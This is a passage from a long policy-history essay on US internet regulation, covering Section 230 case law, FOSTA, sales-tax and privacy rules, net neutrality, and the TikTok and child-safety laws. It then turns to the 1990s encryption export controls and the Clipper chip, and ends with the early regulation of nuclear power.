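The internet policy of the 1990s was a set of separate decisions by Congress, judges and agencies, and later officials could change one without changing the others. Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years in 1998 and later made the ban permanent. Magaziner hoped that industry codes would make a general privacy law unnecessary, but about twenty states have since passed such laws. The text of Section 230 is almost the same as when Cox and Wyden wrote it, yet in 2026 social media companies face more than 3,000 lawsuits over harm to their users.

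### How judges widened Section 230

Cox and Wyden wanted their amendment to reverse the Prodigy libel ruling. Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online settled how far the amendment reached. In April 1995, days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts celebrating the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number. Zeran, who knew nothing about the advertisement, received threatening calls and asked the company to remove it. An employee agreed, but a similar advertisement soon appeared. Zeran sued, arguing that America Online had a duty to act once he had warned it.

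Zeran had a good argument under older law. A bookshop is not liable for a libel in its stock until it knows, or has reason to know, that the libel is there, a rule lawyers call distributor liability. Zeran said that Section 230 stopped courts from treating America Online as a publisher but left its duties as a distributor alone. In November 1997 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, rejected this argument and ruled that America Online was not liable. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is a kind of publisher, and that liability after a warning would give services a reason to restrict speech and to stop policing themselves.

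Other appeals courts largely adopted this reasoning (Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, 2024). Judges relied on Section 230 to dismiss a negligence suit against MySpace over an adult who allegedly abused a child after they met through the site, and to dismiss claims that Facebook had helped terrorists organize attacks. Another appeals court rejected part of Wilkinson's reasoning but still held that Section 230 barred a housing discrimination claim against Craigslist. California's highest court refused to make Yelp take down reviews even though the plaintiffs had won a defamation judgment against the reviewer. The protection does not cover material that a site helps to create, however, and one court let a woman sue Yahoo for breaking a promise to remove a post.

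Critics of these rulings include Justice Clarence Thomas, who suggested in 2020 that Section 230 might never have ended distributor liability. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, also thinks the dominant readings differ substantially from what Congress intended. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have defended a broad reading, but they did so in retrospect and as its supporters, and its text does not mention distributors.

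### What the 2018 sex-trafficking law changed

The strongest challenge to the broad reading of Section 230 involved Backpage, a classified advertising site. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by three young women whom traffickers had sold through the site as minors. The next January, Senate investigators reported that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. The Internet Association, which lobbied for Google, Facebook and other platforms, opposed the first Senate bill but endorsed a revised one in November 2017. The Senate passed the final version in March 2018 by 97 votes to 2, with Wyden voting against it.

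The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, removed Section 230's protection from three kinds of case:

- federal civil suits by trafficking victims, if the conduct also breaks the federal criminal law on trafficking
- state prosecutions for conduct that breaks the same federal law
- state prosecutions for running a website with the intent to promote prostitution, where prostitution is illegal

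It also made the last of these a federal crime. Some courts have read the exception narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that victims suing Reddit had to show that it knowingly took part in trafficking, and that they had shown only that it "turned a blind eye".

The law's effects are hard to isolate because federal agents seized Backpage five days before President Trump signed it. They did not need the new law, since Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programs for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had charged the new crime once and that no victim had won damages under the section creating it. Many sites had moved overseas, where investigators found evidence harder to get.

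Helen Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith found in 2022 that the number of sex advertisements recovered after the shutdowns, mostly on offshore sites. They found no statistically significant change in trafficking arrests, rapes or killings of women. The law professor Eric Goldman, who had testified against the bill, presents their results as proof that the law failed in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022). But arrests depend on how hard the police look as well as on how much trafficking there is. Zeng, Chen and colleagues used prices instead in *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?* and concluded that the law had made it harder to sell minors online. Danaher and Smith worked on both papers, so the difference in findings has more to do with measures than with politics.

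Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, surveyed 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street. Its report, *Erased*, describes how those working online lost income and ways to screen clients. The samples are small and the group opposed the law, but the account is plausible because Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including the lawful parts, to avoid the risk of being sued.

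### Repeal bills and addiction suits

Members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills to amend Section 230 in each of the two Congresses between 2019 and 2022, but none passed. Brannon and Holmes point out that some of the bills would make platforms remove harmful material more often, while others would make them remove lawful speech less often, and that these goals can conflict.

Repealing Section 230 attracts both camps because neither has to say what should replace it. On December 17, 2025, five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. Its lead sponsor, Lindsey Graham, said in *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025) that Section 230 protects companies from "the people whose lives they destroy". Another sponsor, Charles Grassley, had promoted an internet pornography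 bill during the scare of 1995. A day earlier, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced a House bill for a different reason, complaining that platforms use Section 230 to censor. Her *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) faults Congress for not putting an expiry date in the 1996 law. The Senate bill had not left committee by June 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* page.

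Judges have moved faster than legislators. In July 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be its own protected expression. The next month the Third Circuit used that holding against TikTok. A mother had sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression rather than somebody else's content, so Section 230 did not cover them. The Supreme Court had declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations in a 2023 case, as AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* recounts.

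Other plaintiffs avoid the question by suing over design, claiming that features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications addict children whatever the posts contain. A Los Angeles jury accepted such a claim in 2026 and found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

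On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued. Meta and TikTok had wanted to appeal before trial, and the ruling let more than 3,000 suits go ahead. Mike Masnick, a longtime defender of the law, argued in Techdirt that it was meant to get suits dismissed early, because a small site that wins after years in court may still be ruined. He cites the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says congressional negotiators added the words "No cause of action may be brought" to stop lawsuits. The historical evidence favors Masnick and Kosseff, but Meta can afford trials, so the cost would fall mostly on its smaller competitors. Also in August, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a similar case from Nevada.

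### The tax ban and the sales-tax ruling

Congress renewed the moratorium on internet access taxes in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then several times for shorter periods, and made it permanent in February 2016 as part of a customs law. The states that already taxed access had to stop by the middle of 2020. The moratorium became easier to defend over time, because in 1998 it protected a small industry, but by 2016 letting it lapse would have allowed a new tax on the monthly bill of nearly every household.

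Online shops' freedom from collecting sales tax had looked more secure, but it ended in the opposite way. It rested on the 1992 Supreme Court decision about a mail-order company. The Senate voted in 2013 to let states require collection, but the House never took up the bill. Amazon supported the change because it was building warehouses across the country and would soon have to collect the tax in most states anyway, while many smaller rivals would not.

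To get the Court to reconsider its 1992 decision, South Dakota then passed a law that contradicted it. The law applied to sellers with more than $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year in the state. In June 2018 the justices upheld the state's approach by five votes to four in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. Federal auditors had estimated in 2017 that states could collect $8 billion to $13 billion more a year from remote sellers. By 2023 every state with a general sales tax had adopted a similar rule.

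### Privacy without a general law

At the New York meeting in June 1998, Magaziner said there was still time for self-regulation of privacy to work but that future regulation could depend on the industry's progress in the coming months, Internet News reported. The industry had made some progress by 2000, when an FTC survey found that 88 percent of a random sample of websites posted some statement about personal information, compared with 14 percent two years earlier. But only 20 percent at least partly met all four of the agency's standards, on notice, choice, access and security. In May 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a general law on online privacy. The following year a new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request and promised to enforce existing law instead.

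Congress has not passed a general privacy law since. The FTC can punish a company that breaks its promises, as it did in 2019 when it fined Facebook $5 billion, but this gives firms a reason to promise little. Congress has passed laws protecting particular kinds of data, such as medical and financial records, and in the current Congress the Senate has passed a bill extending privacy protection to teenagers.

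California filled part of the gap, first with a 2003 law that required websites to post privacy policies. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the ballot, and legislators passed a compromise within days so that he would withdraw his. The compromise gave Californians the right to see the data companies held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. By 2025 at least 19 states had general privacy laws. Most let a company collect data until a customer objects, so they remain permissive about the release of new services but add duties afterward.

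Technology companies then began asking for the federal law they had resisted, provided it would override, or preempt, state laws. In 2022 a House committee approved such a bill by 53 votes to 2. It never reached the floor, largely because California's leaders did not want to lose the law their state had passed in the absence of a federal one.

### Four reversals on net neutrality

The thousands of small internet providers of the 1990s depended on the FCC's requirement that telephone companies carry their traffic. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an "information service", the statutory successor to the "enhanced services" it had left unregulated since 1980, so cable companies did not have to open their lines to other providers. In 2005 it ended telephone companies' duty to do so for high-speed service. Most homes ended up with a choice of one or two high-speed providers.

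Net neutrality is the principle that broadband providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing sites or charging them for priority. The FCC's power to impose it depended on the old question of which legal category broadband belonged in. In 2015 the agency's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans and reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, which gave the agency authority similar to its power over telephone companies. A Republican majority reversed this in 2017 and a Democratic majority restored it in April 2024, both by three to two. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck the rules down.

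The Sixth Circuit's decision may be the last for a long time. Judges had long deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the FCC could use the same words to support opposite policies. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit therefore read the statute for itself and held that broadband is an information service, so a future FCC can't simply vote to reclassify it. The Senate voted in 2018 to keep the 2015 net neutrality rules and the House voted in 2019 to restore them, but neither measure passed the other chamber. California's own net neutrality law remains in force.

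### Controls for security and child safety

Congress has been more willing to control online services when it could describe the problem as something other than the internet. In April 2024 it passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in January 2025. It treated the law as neutral toward the content of speech, since Congress had singled out TikTok because of its foreign control, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains.

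The TikTok law closely fits the explanation that governments control technology for security reasons. It treated companies differently by nationality, leaving American apps that gathered similar data free to continue. Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, repeatedly postponed enforcement until American-led investors took control in January 2026. Techdirt reported that July that ByteDance had kept 19.9 percent and that users still had the same app. By then, government lawyers had decided that officials could use it again on government devices. Either the new owners had solved the security problem, or the threat had mattered less to the administration than to Congress.

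Arguments for protecting children online have succeeded in court after failing in the 1990s. Texas passed a law in 2023 requiring commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025, by six votes to three. In 2004 the Court had refused to let the government enforce the 1998 law on similar material because parents could use filters. In 2025 it applied a less demanding test. The Congressional Research Service points out that under the old laws a publisher faced prosecution and could offer age checks as a defense, while Texas has to prove that a site made no check. Visitors can still avoid the checks by disguising their location or using sites that ignore the law.

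The ruling leaves open whether states may keep children off ordinary social media, which carries mostly lawful speech. Federal trial judges have blocked most such laws, but the Eleventh Circuit let Florida begin enforcing its law in November 2025 while the case continued. The law bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15.

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown within 48 hours of a request. It covers AI-made fakes as well as real photographs, and the FTC enforces it. Congress left Section 230's text alone, but it gave these victims a version of what Zeran had sought, a duty for platforms to act after a warning. Record companies had gained a similar protection for copyright in 1998.

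Congress is divided over whether platforms should owe young users a broader "duty of care", meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Senators wanted this duty, and it became the main dispute after the House passed a package of online protections for children in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and AI chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the House version "toothless".

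### Success and its costs

Europe's early internet policy was closer to America's than its reputation suggests. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring a license just to operate online and from making services monitor everything their users posted. A host avoided liability for illegal material only if it did not know about the material or removed it promptly after learning of it, which was roughly the rule Zeran had argued for in his suit against America Online. The Digital Services Act, which applied in full from February 2024, kept this exemption and added duties. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union must assess each year the risks they create, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue. The European Commission issued the first, of €120 million, against X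 in December 2025.

Supporters of the American approach credit it with producing the world's largest internet companies. Rinehart (2024) argues in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* that platforms flourished because the government policed fraud, protected competition and otherwise left them alone. The best evidence concerns particular rules. In 2011 the economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker compared surveys of people who had and had not seen online advertisements. They found that after European countries restricted the tracking of internet users, advertisements there became about 65 percent less effective at making people want to buy, relative to those elsewhere. Advertising paid for most free online services, so a loss of that size would have made it harder to start one in Europe.

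That finding shows that a privacy rule had a drawback, but not that the lack of one created Google. American firms also had a single large market, far more venture capital and universities that the government had paid to develop computer networks. Microsoft, Intel and Oracle led their industries before the Framework. The two continents' liability rules differed mainly in what happened after a complaint, which seems too small to explain the gap between their industries. Alibaba and Tencent grew under strict controls in China, though China also shut out many of their foreign rivals.

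Critics answer that the policy put off problems that the public later had to deal with. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, defended an AI safety bill in 2024 by citing the "hard lessons" of letting technology grow unchecked. States lost billions of dollars a year in uncollected sales tax, which gave online sellers an advantage over local shops for two decades. The strongest evidence of harm to users comes from a 2022 study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students' health surveys before and after it arrived with surveys at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival increased the share of students reporting severe depression by about 7 percent and anxiety disorders by about 20 percent.

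These results support the critics' claims about harm more than their proposed remedies. A licensing office could not have found the effect in 2004, because nobody could measure it until students were using the site. Online markets are also hard to correct after they have formed, as FOSTA showed when the advertisers moved abroad. The critics' case is strongest on liability. A rule that made platforms responsible once they knew of an injury would not have required anyone to predict the future, and European companies worked under such a rule from 2000. The drawback, as Wilkinson feared, is that a cautious service will delete lawful posts when somebody complains.

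## Encryption controls, 1993 to 2000

While the Clinton administration urged governments to leave online commerce alone, it required American companies to get a license before selling strong encryption abroad. One president made both policies in the same decade, and firms such as Hewlett-Packard and AT&T had a stake in both. The main differences were that officials described encryption as a danger to national security, and that the State Department and the intelligence agencies were in charge of encryption policy. The comparison is imperfect because existing law also differed. The FCC had left computer services unregulated since 1980, whereas the State Department classed encryption with weapons.

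### Why key length matters

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, with its length measured in bits (binary digits). An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the method has to try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key.

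*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) estimates that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month. At the same speed, a 56-bit message would have taken more than 5,000 years. Spy agencies have far faster machines, but even weak encryption hinders them. Their equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify whether a message is worth recording, which it can't do if most messages are encrypted.

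Whitfield Diffie took part in the dispute and also wrote about its history. In 1976 he and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. Online shops depend on it because they cannot deliver a secret key to every customer beforehand. Diffie and Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that exported its products.

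### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War nearly all buyers of encryption were governments. The State Department put every kind of encryption on the munitions list, its register of military goods that need an export license, and took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In the late 1970s the NSA sought legal limits on academic research into codes. It hoped a committee would support this, but the committee recommended only that researchers submit their papers voluntarily, so the agency relied on export rules instead.

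A munitions license covered one product and one named customer, and could take months to get. Officials could refuse it even if a foreign firm was ready to supply the same thing. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software, agreed on quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. The State Department denied most applications to export anything stronger, though it was more lenient with products that protected financial data.

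Anyone in the United States could use encryption of any strength, but the government restricted exports of strong encryption. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and many could not afford to build separate versions for export and domestic sale. Americans therefore often got the weak version too, so the export controls largely determined what people could buy at home, despite the government's permissive domestic stance. No disaster had prompted the export controls, which counts against the idea that controls follow visible harm.

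### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, three months after taking office, the Clinton administration announced a telephone chip that would encrypt calls but still let the police listen. In 1992, under the previous president, the NSA had begun discussing how to deal with the spread of encryption, and the FBI feared losing its wiretaps. In John Kingdon's terms, the agencies already had a proposal in the policy stream when the new president arrived.

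*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), written by campaigners for strong encryption, describes the Clipper chip scheme. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and the other by the Treasury Department. The chip sent a coded field with each call, and investigators with legal authority could use that field and both halves of the key to decode the conversation. The keys were 80 bits long, and the NSA kept the encryption method secret. Clipper thus protected users better than most products on sale, except against the American government.

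The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip as a "voluntary program." Nobody had to buy it, but the government planned to buy enough that other customers would follow. Clinton directed the attorney general to pay for some of the devices with money from forfeited assets, according to the White House.

When NIST asked for comments, it received 320, of which two were favorable. People who write to a standards agency are not typical of the public, but a CNN/*Time* poll in March 1994 also found 80 percent of Americans opposed. Privacy groups did not trust the government with the keys. Computer companies objected to an expensive chip with a single supplier and feared that officials would later make it compulsory. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code whose keys the government held. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University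 computer scientist, led an outside review of the NSA's method and found it sound. She defended the chip as a way to balance privacy against the needs of society.

The administration nevertheless made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could defeat the chip's police access. The receiving chip checked the police field with a code of only 16 bits, so a user could generate false fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The police would then be unable to decrypt the call. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but the chip had found few buyers anyway, and by January 1995 an industry analyst was calling it dead. The export rules, which did not depend on willing customers as Clipper did, lasted five years longer.

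### Publishing code as an export

The export rules also applied to people who gave software away. In 1991 a programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. People uploaded it only to American sites, but foreigners soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over a possible illegal export, then dropped the case in 1996 without explanation.

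By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in type that scanners could easily read, and officials did not object. In 1994 the State Department had likewise allowed Phil Karn, an engineer, to send a printed book of encryption code abroad but not a floppy disk holding the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption method he had invented. Officials said he needed one for the program, for a mathematical paper about it and for instructions in English. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. Another judge dismissed a similar claim by Philip Karn the same year.

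### The move from State to Commerce

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Many critics of the administration expected the study committee to endorse its policy, because 13 of the 16 members received security clearances and the chair was a former deputy secretary of state. But the committee concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The members with clearances added that the public could debate the policy reasonably without secret information, which undercut the security agencies' best argument for deciding the matter themselves.

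The committee wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", with 56-bit products easy to export. Stronger products would be exported quickly only to approved companies that agreed to decrypt data on a lawful request. The committee also advised against pushing the public to adopt escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key, because nobody had run such a system at large scale.

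In October 1996, Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", the new name for escrow. Gore called the plan "broadly consistent" with the committee's advice, but the committee had not asked for that promise on 56-bit products.

On November 15, 1996, Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. He took precautions against the policy change that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's work would predict from a new venue. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a memorandum whose recipients included the directors of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, kept case-by-case review. It also classed posting encryption software online as an export unless the person posting it took adequate steps to keep it from going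 abroad.

Commerce officials normally considered whether foreign buyers could get a product elsewhere, but Clinton's accompanying executive order exempted encryption from that test. Licensing staff moved from the State Department to Commerce, and Justice Department officials joined the process. Diffie and Landau recall an expectation of "more change of form than substance".

### Two stances in one document

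The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the White House released the following July, contains both policies. Its section on technical standards says that "the marketplace, not governments, should determine technical standards". Its section on security calls strong encryption "a double-edged sword", because it protects trade secrets but also hides the messages of criminals and terrorists. The Framework promotes key recovery, supports a law on when police could obtain keys, and defends the remaining export controls.

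The Framework described key recovery as "market-driven", like the rest of its proposals, and argued that a company that lost its only key could lose its records forever. That is a sensible reason to keep a spare key to stored files, but the police wanted to listen to telephone calls, and callers have no need for a spare key once a call has ended. Companies that promised key recovery did so largely because the government would not otherwise let them export. The Framework also warned against governments that restricted "the type of information transmitted" or controlled the development of standards. At the time, American officials were restricting what information Bernstein could transmit and trying to control encryption standards through key recovery.

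Security framing, backed by agencies with the authority to act on it, explains the controlling stance better than lobbying power or inherited law does. Both sections concerned the same industry, so its lobbying power cannot explain why they differ. Inherited law explains more, since encryption was already on the munitions list and online shops were on no list. But the drafters questioned the inherited rules for broadcasting and telephones and not those for munitions, and no old statute required the administration to launch the Clipper chip.

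### How the controls fell

The government relaxed the export rules in stages.

| Date | Longest keys for general export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Approved methods only |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | A promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | A technical review, with no key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length | A technical review, with licenses for many sales to foreign governments |

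Each concession on export controls came late. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the government freed 56-bit exports, but by then customers expected 128 bits. A June 1999 study at George Washington University found that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products, and that these products were comparable in quality to American ones.

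The administration tried to persuade other governments to adopt similar controls. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse key recovery in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. American negotiators had more success in 1998, when the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to exempt mass-market encryption products only if their keys were 64 bits or shorter. But each country applied the agreement as it saw fit. European support weakened further after reports that an American-led surveillance network, Echelon, was intercepting commercial communications.

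Bernstein won again on May 6, 1999, when two of three Ninth Circuit judges held in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before speech. The government argued that code differs from other writing because it can operate a computer. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She also objected that officials had unlimited discretion, that applications referred to the president had no deadline for a decision, and that courts could not review refusals.

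The judges had also declined to separate the rules on source code from those on other encryption products, as the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) points out, so their ruling threatened the whole system of encryption controls. But the trial court's order was on hold during the appeal, and on September 30 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

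Congress was also considering a House bill to lift most of the controls. The bill had 258 sponsors, a majority of the chamber, and by the summer of 1999 it had passed through all five committees with jurisdiction. It lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, and the armed services and intelligence committees had approved versions that kept strong controls. On September 16, before the full House could vote, the White House announced that it would remove nearly all the limits itself. Gore was running for president and wanted support in Silicon Valley. By changing the regulations instead of accepting a new law, the administration kept the power to tighten the controls later.

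The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad after a single technical review, and could ship 30 days after filing a complete request unless officials objected. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed anyone to post freely available source code online after notifying the bureau, for example by email. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. Officials now paid less attention to a product's strength and more to its buyer, as the security explanation predicts.

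The spread of encryption beyond American control was the main reason the old policy ended. Kehl and colleagues give much of the credit to the coalition of companies, technologists and privacy groups that defeated Clipper, but that coalition had made similar arguments about exports for years without getting the controls lifted. By 1999 foreign firms and volunteer programmers could supply encryption that American companies could not export, so the controls cost American companies more and did less to keep encryption from foreign users. Estimates of the cost are uncertain. One institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the National Research Council had warned that ending American controls would not by itself guarantee sales abroad.

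But foreign products had been on sale for years before the White House gave way in September 1999, so they do not explain the timing. The House bill and Gore's campaign explain it better. The security agencies may also have been less united by then. Officials had publicly defended the controls by talking about criminals, and their proposals came to serve police with court orders more than spies who wanted to collect messages in bulk. Diffie and Landau believe the intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm as a result.

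The other pressures had narrower effects. The National Research Council's advice on 56-bit products took two years to become policy, and the transfer to Commerce changed little at first. Bernstein's case probably does more to explain why published source code was treated leniently than why commercial products were freed. Steele, the EFF's director of legal services, complained that the September announcement did not acknowledge the court rulings. But the new rules helped the government avoid a final judgment. Bernstein's lawyer, Cohn (2000), reported in *Bernstein case remanded to panel* that the Ninth Circuit had returned the case in January to the original three judges to consider the changes. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court.

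In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports to member states and close partners, and the United States soon did the same for sales to those countries. The United States kept the relaxed rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

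## Nuclear power in the United States since 1946

Nuclear power began under far stricter rules than encryption, which Americans could use freely at home even while the government regulated its export as a munition. Congress's first law on nuclear power, passed in 1946, barred private companies from owning a reactor or the fuel to run one.

### A government monopoly

A reactor splits uranium or plutonium atoms to make heat, which boils water to drive a turbine. The same materials can fuel a bomb, and a reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium, so legislators who wanted to control bombs had to control reactors too.

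President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act established "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" and gave the monopoly to a new civilian body, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Information about weapons and their materials was secret from its creation unless the AEC released it, and anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The bill was at first meant to spread scientific knowledge, but after the public learned in February 1946 that Soviet spies in Canada had obtained atomic secrets, a section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control".

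Congress mentioned peaceful uses of nuclear energy only in passing, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two staff historians at the agency that regulates reactors today. Hopes for such uses were already high. *Newsweek*'s list of possibilities included home power plants and tiny generators wired into clothes to keep people warm in winter.

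Security concerns best explain the 1946 law. The atomic bombings had done visible harm, but Congress was guarding against spies and rival governments and hardly thought about reactor accidents. There was no nuclear industry to lobby for or against the government monopoly, and no earlier statute covered atomic energy.

### Why Congress opened the industry

Eight years later, rivalry with the Soviet Union led officials to adopt the opposite policy. Forecasters saw no immediate need for atomic electricity, but Britain was making progress with reactors. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and said energy-poor countries would drift toward Moscow if the Soviets won. That December, President Eisenhower told the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that the most destructive of forces could benefit mankind. Officials now described the technology as an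 asset to show the world as well as a secret to protect.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the industry, protect the public from it, and continue making weapons.

A utility needed a construction permit and later an operating license. To get the permit, it had to submit only enough information to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public, not a finished design. Atomic Energy Commission officials worried more about deterring investors than about approving a dangerous plant. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

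In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody yet had enough information to be sure it would be safe there. The AEC refused to give the report to Michigan's governor and approved the permit by three votes to one. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking.

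Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supervised all this. It had exclusive jurisdiction over every bill on nuclear matters, civilian or military, and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The committee's leaders were furious about the Detroit permit, but they too wanted more reactors. In 1956 its Democrats narrowly failed to pass a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants itself.

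### Who would pay for an accident

Utilities were less eager than the government for nuclear plants, which cost more to build than coal plants. Insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. That was more than any other American industry could buy, but a 1957 AEC study estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that without a government insurance plan the company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois.

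Congress responded in August 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The government added $500 million of cover for each accident to the $60 million available from private insurers, and capped the industry's total liability at $560 million. Walker and Wellock report that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check". Victims gained a fund to claim from, but lost the right to recover more than the cap unless Congress voted more money.

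Under the 1957 arrangement, the government kept control over permission but was generous to companies on liability. Industry lobbying shaped the liability terms, since companies asked for insurance and threatened to leave without it. But the AEC and the Joint Committee also wanted the law, because they were trying to attract companies to an industry that did not yet exist on any scale.

Anderson attached conditions that the AEC disliked. The safety committee became a permanent body whose reports on license applications were public, and every reactor application now required a public hearing. Opponents of nuclear power later made heavy use of those hearings.

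### How Baumgartner and Jones measured the change

For more than a decade, this small group of officials, legislators and companies controlled nuclear policy almost alone. Baumgartner and Jones made the group's rise and fall the main example of their theory of policy images and venues. In their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), they said that Americans who in 1955 expected electricity "too cheap to meter" were just as sure two decades later that nuclear power was dangerous and "somehow devious".

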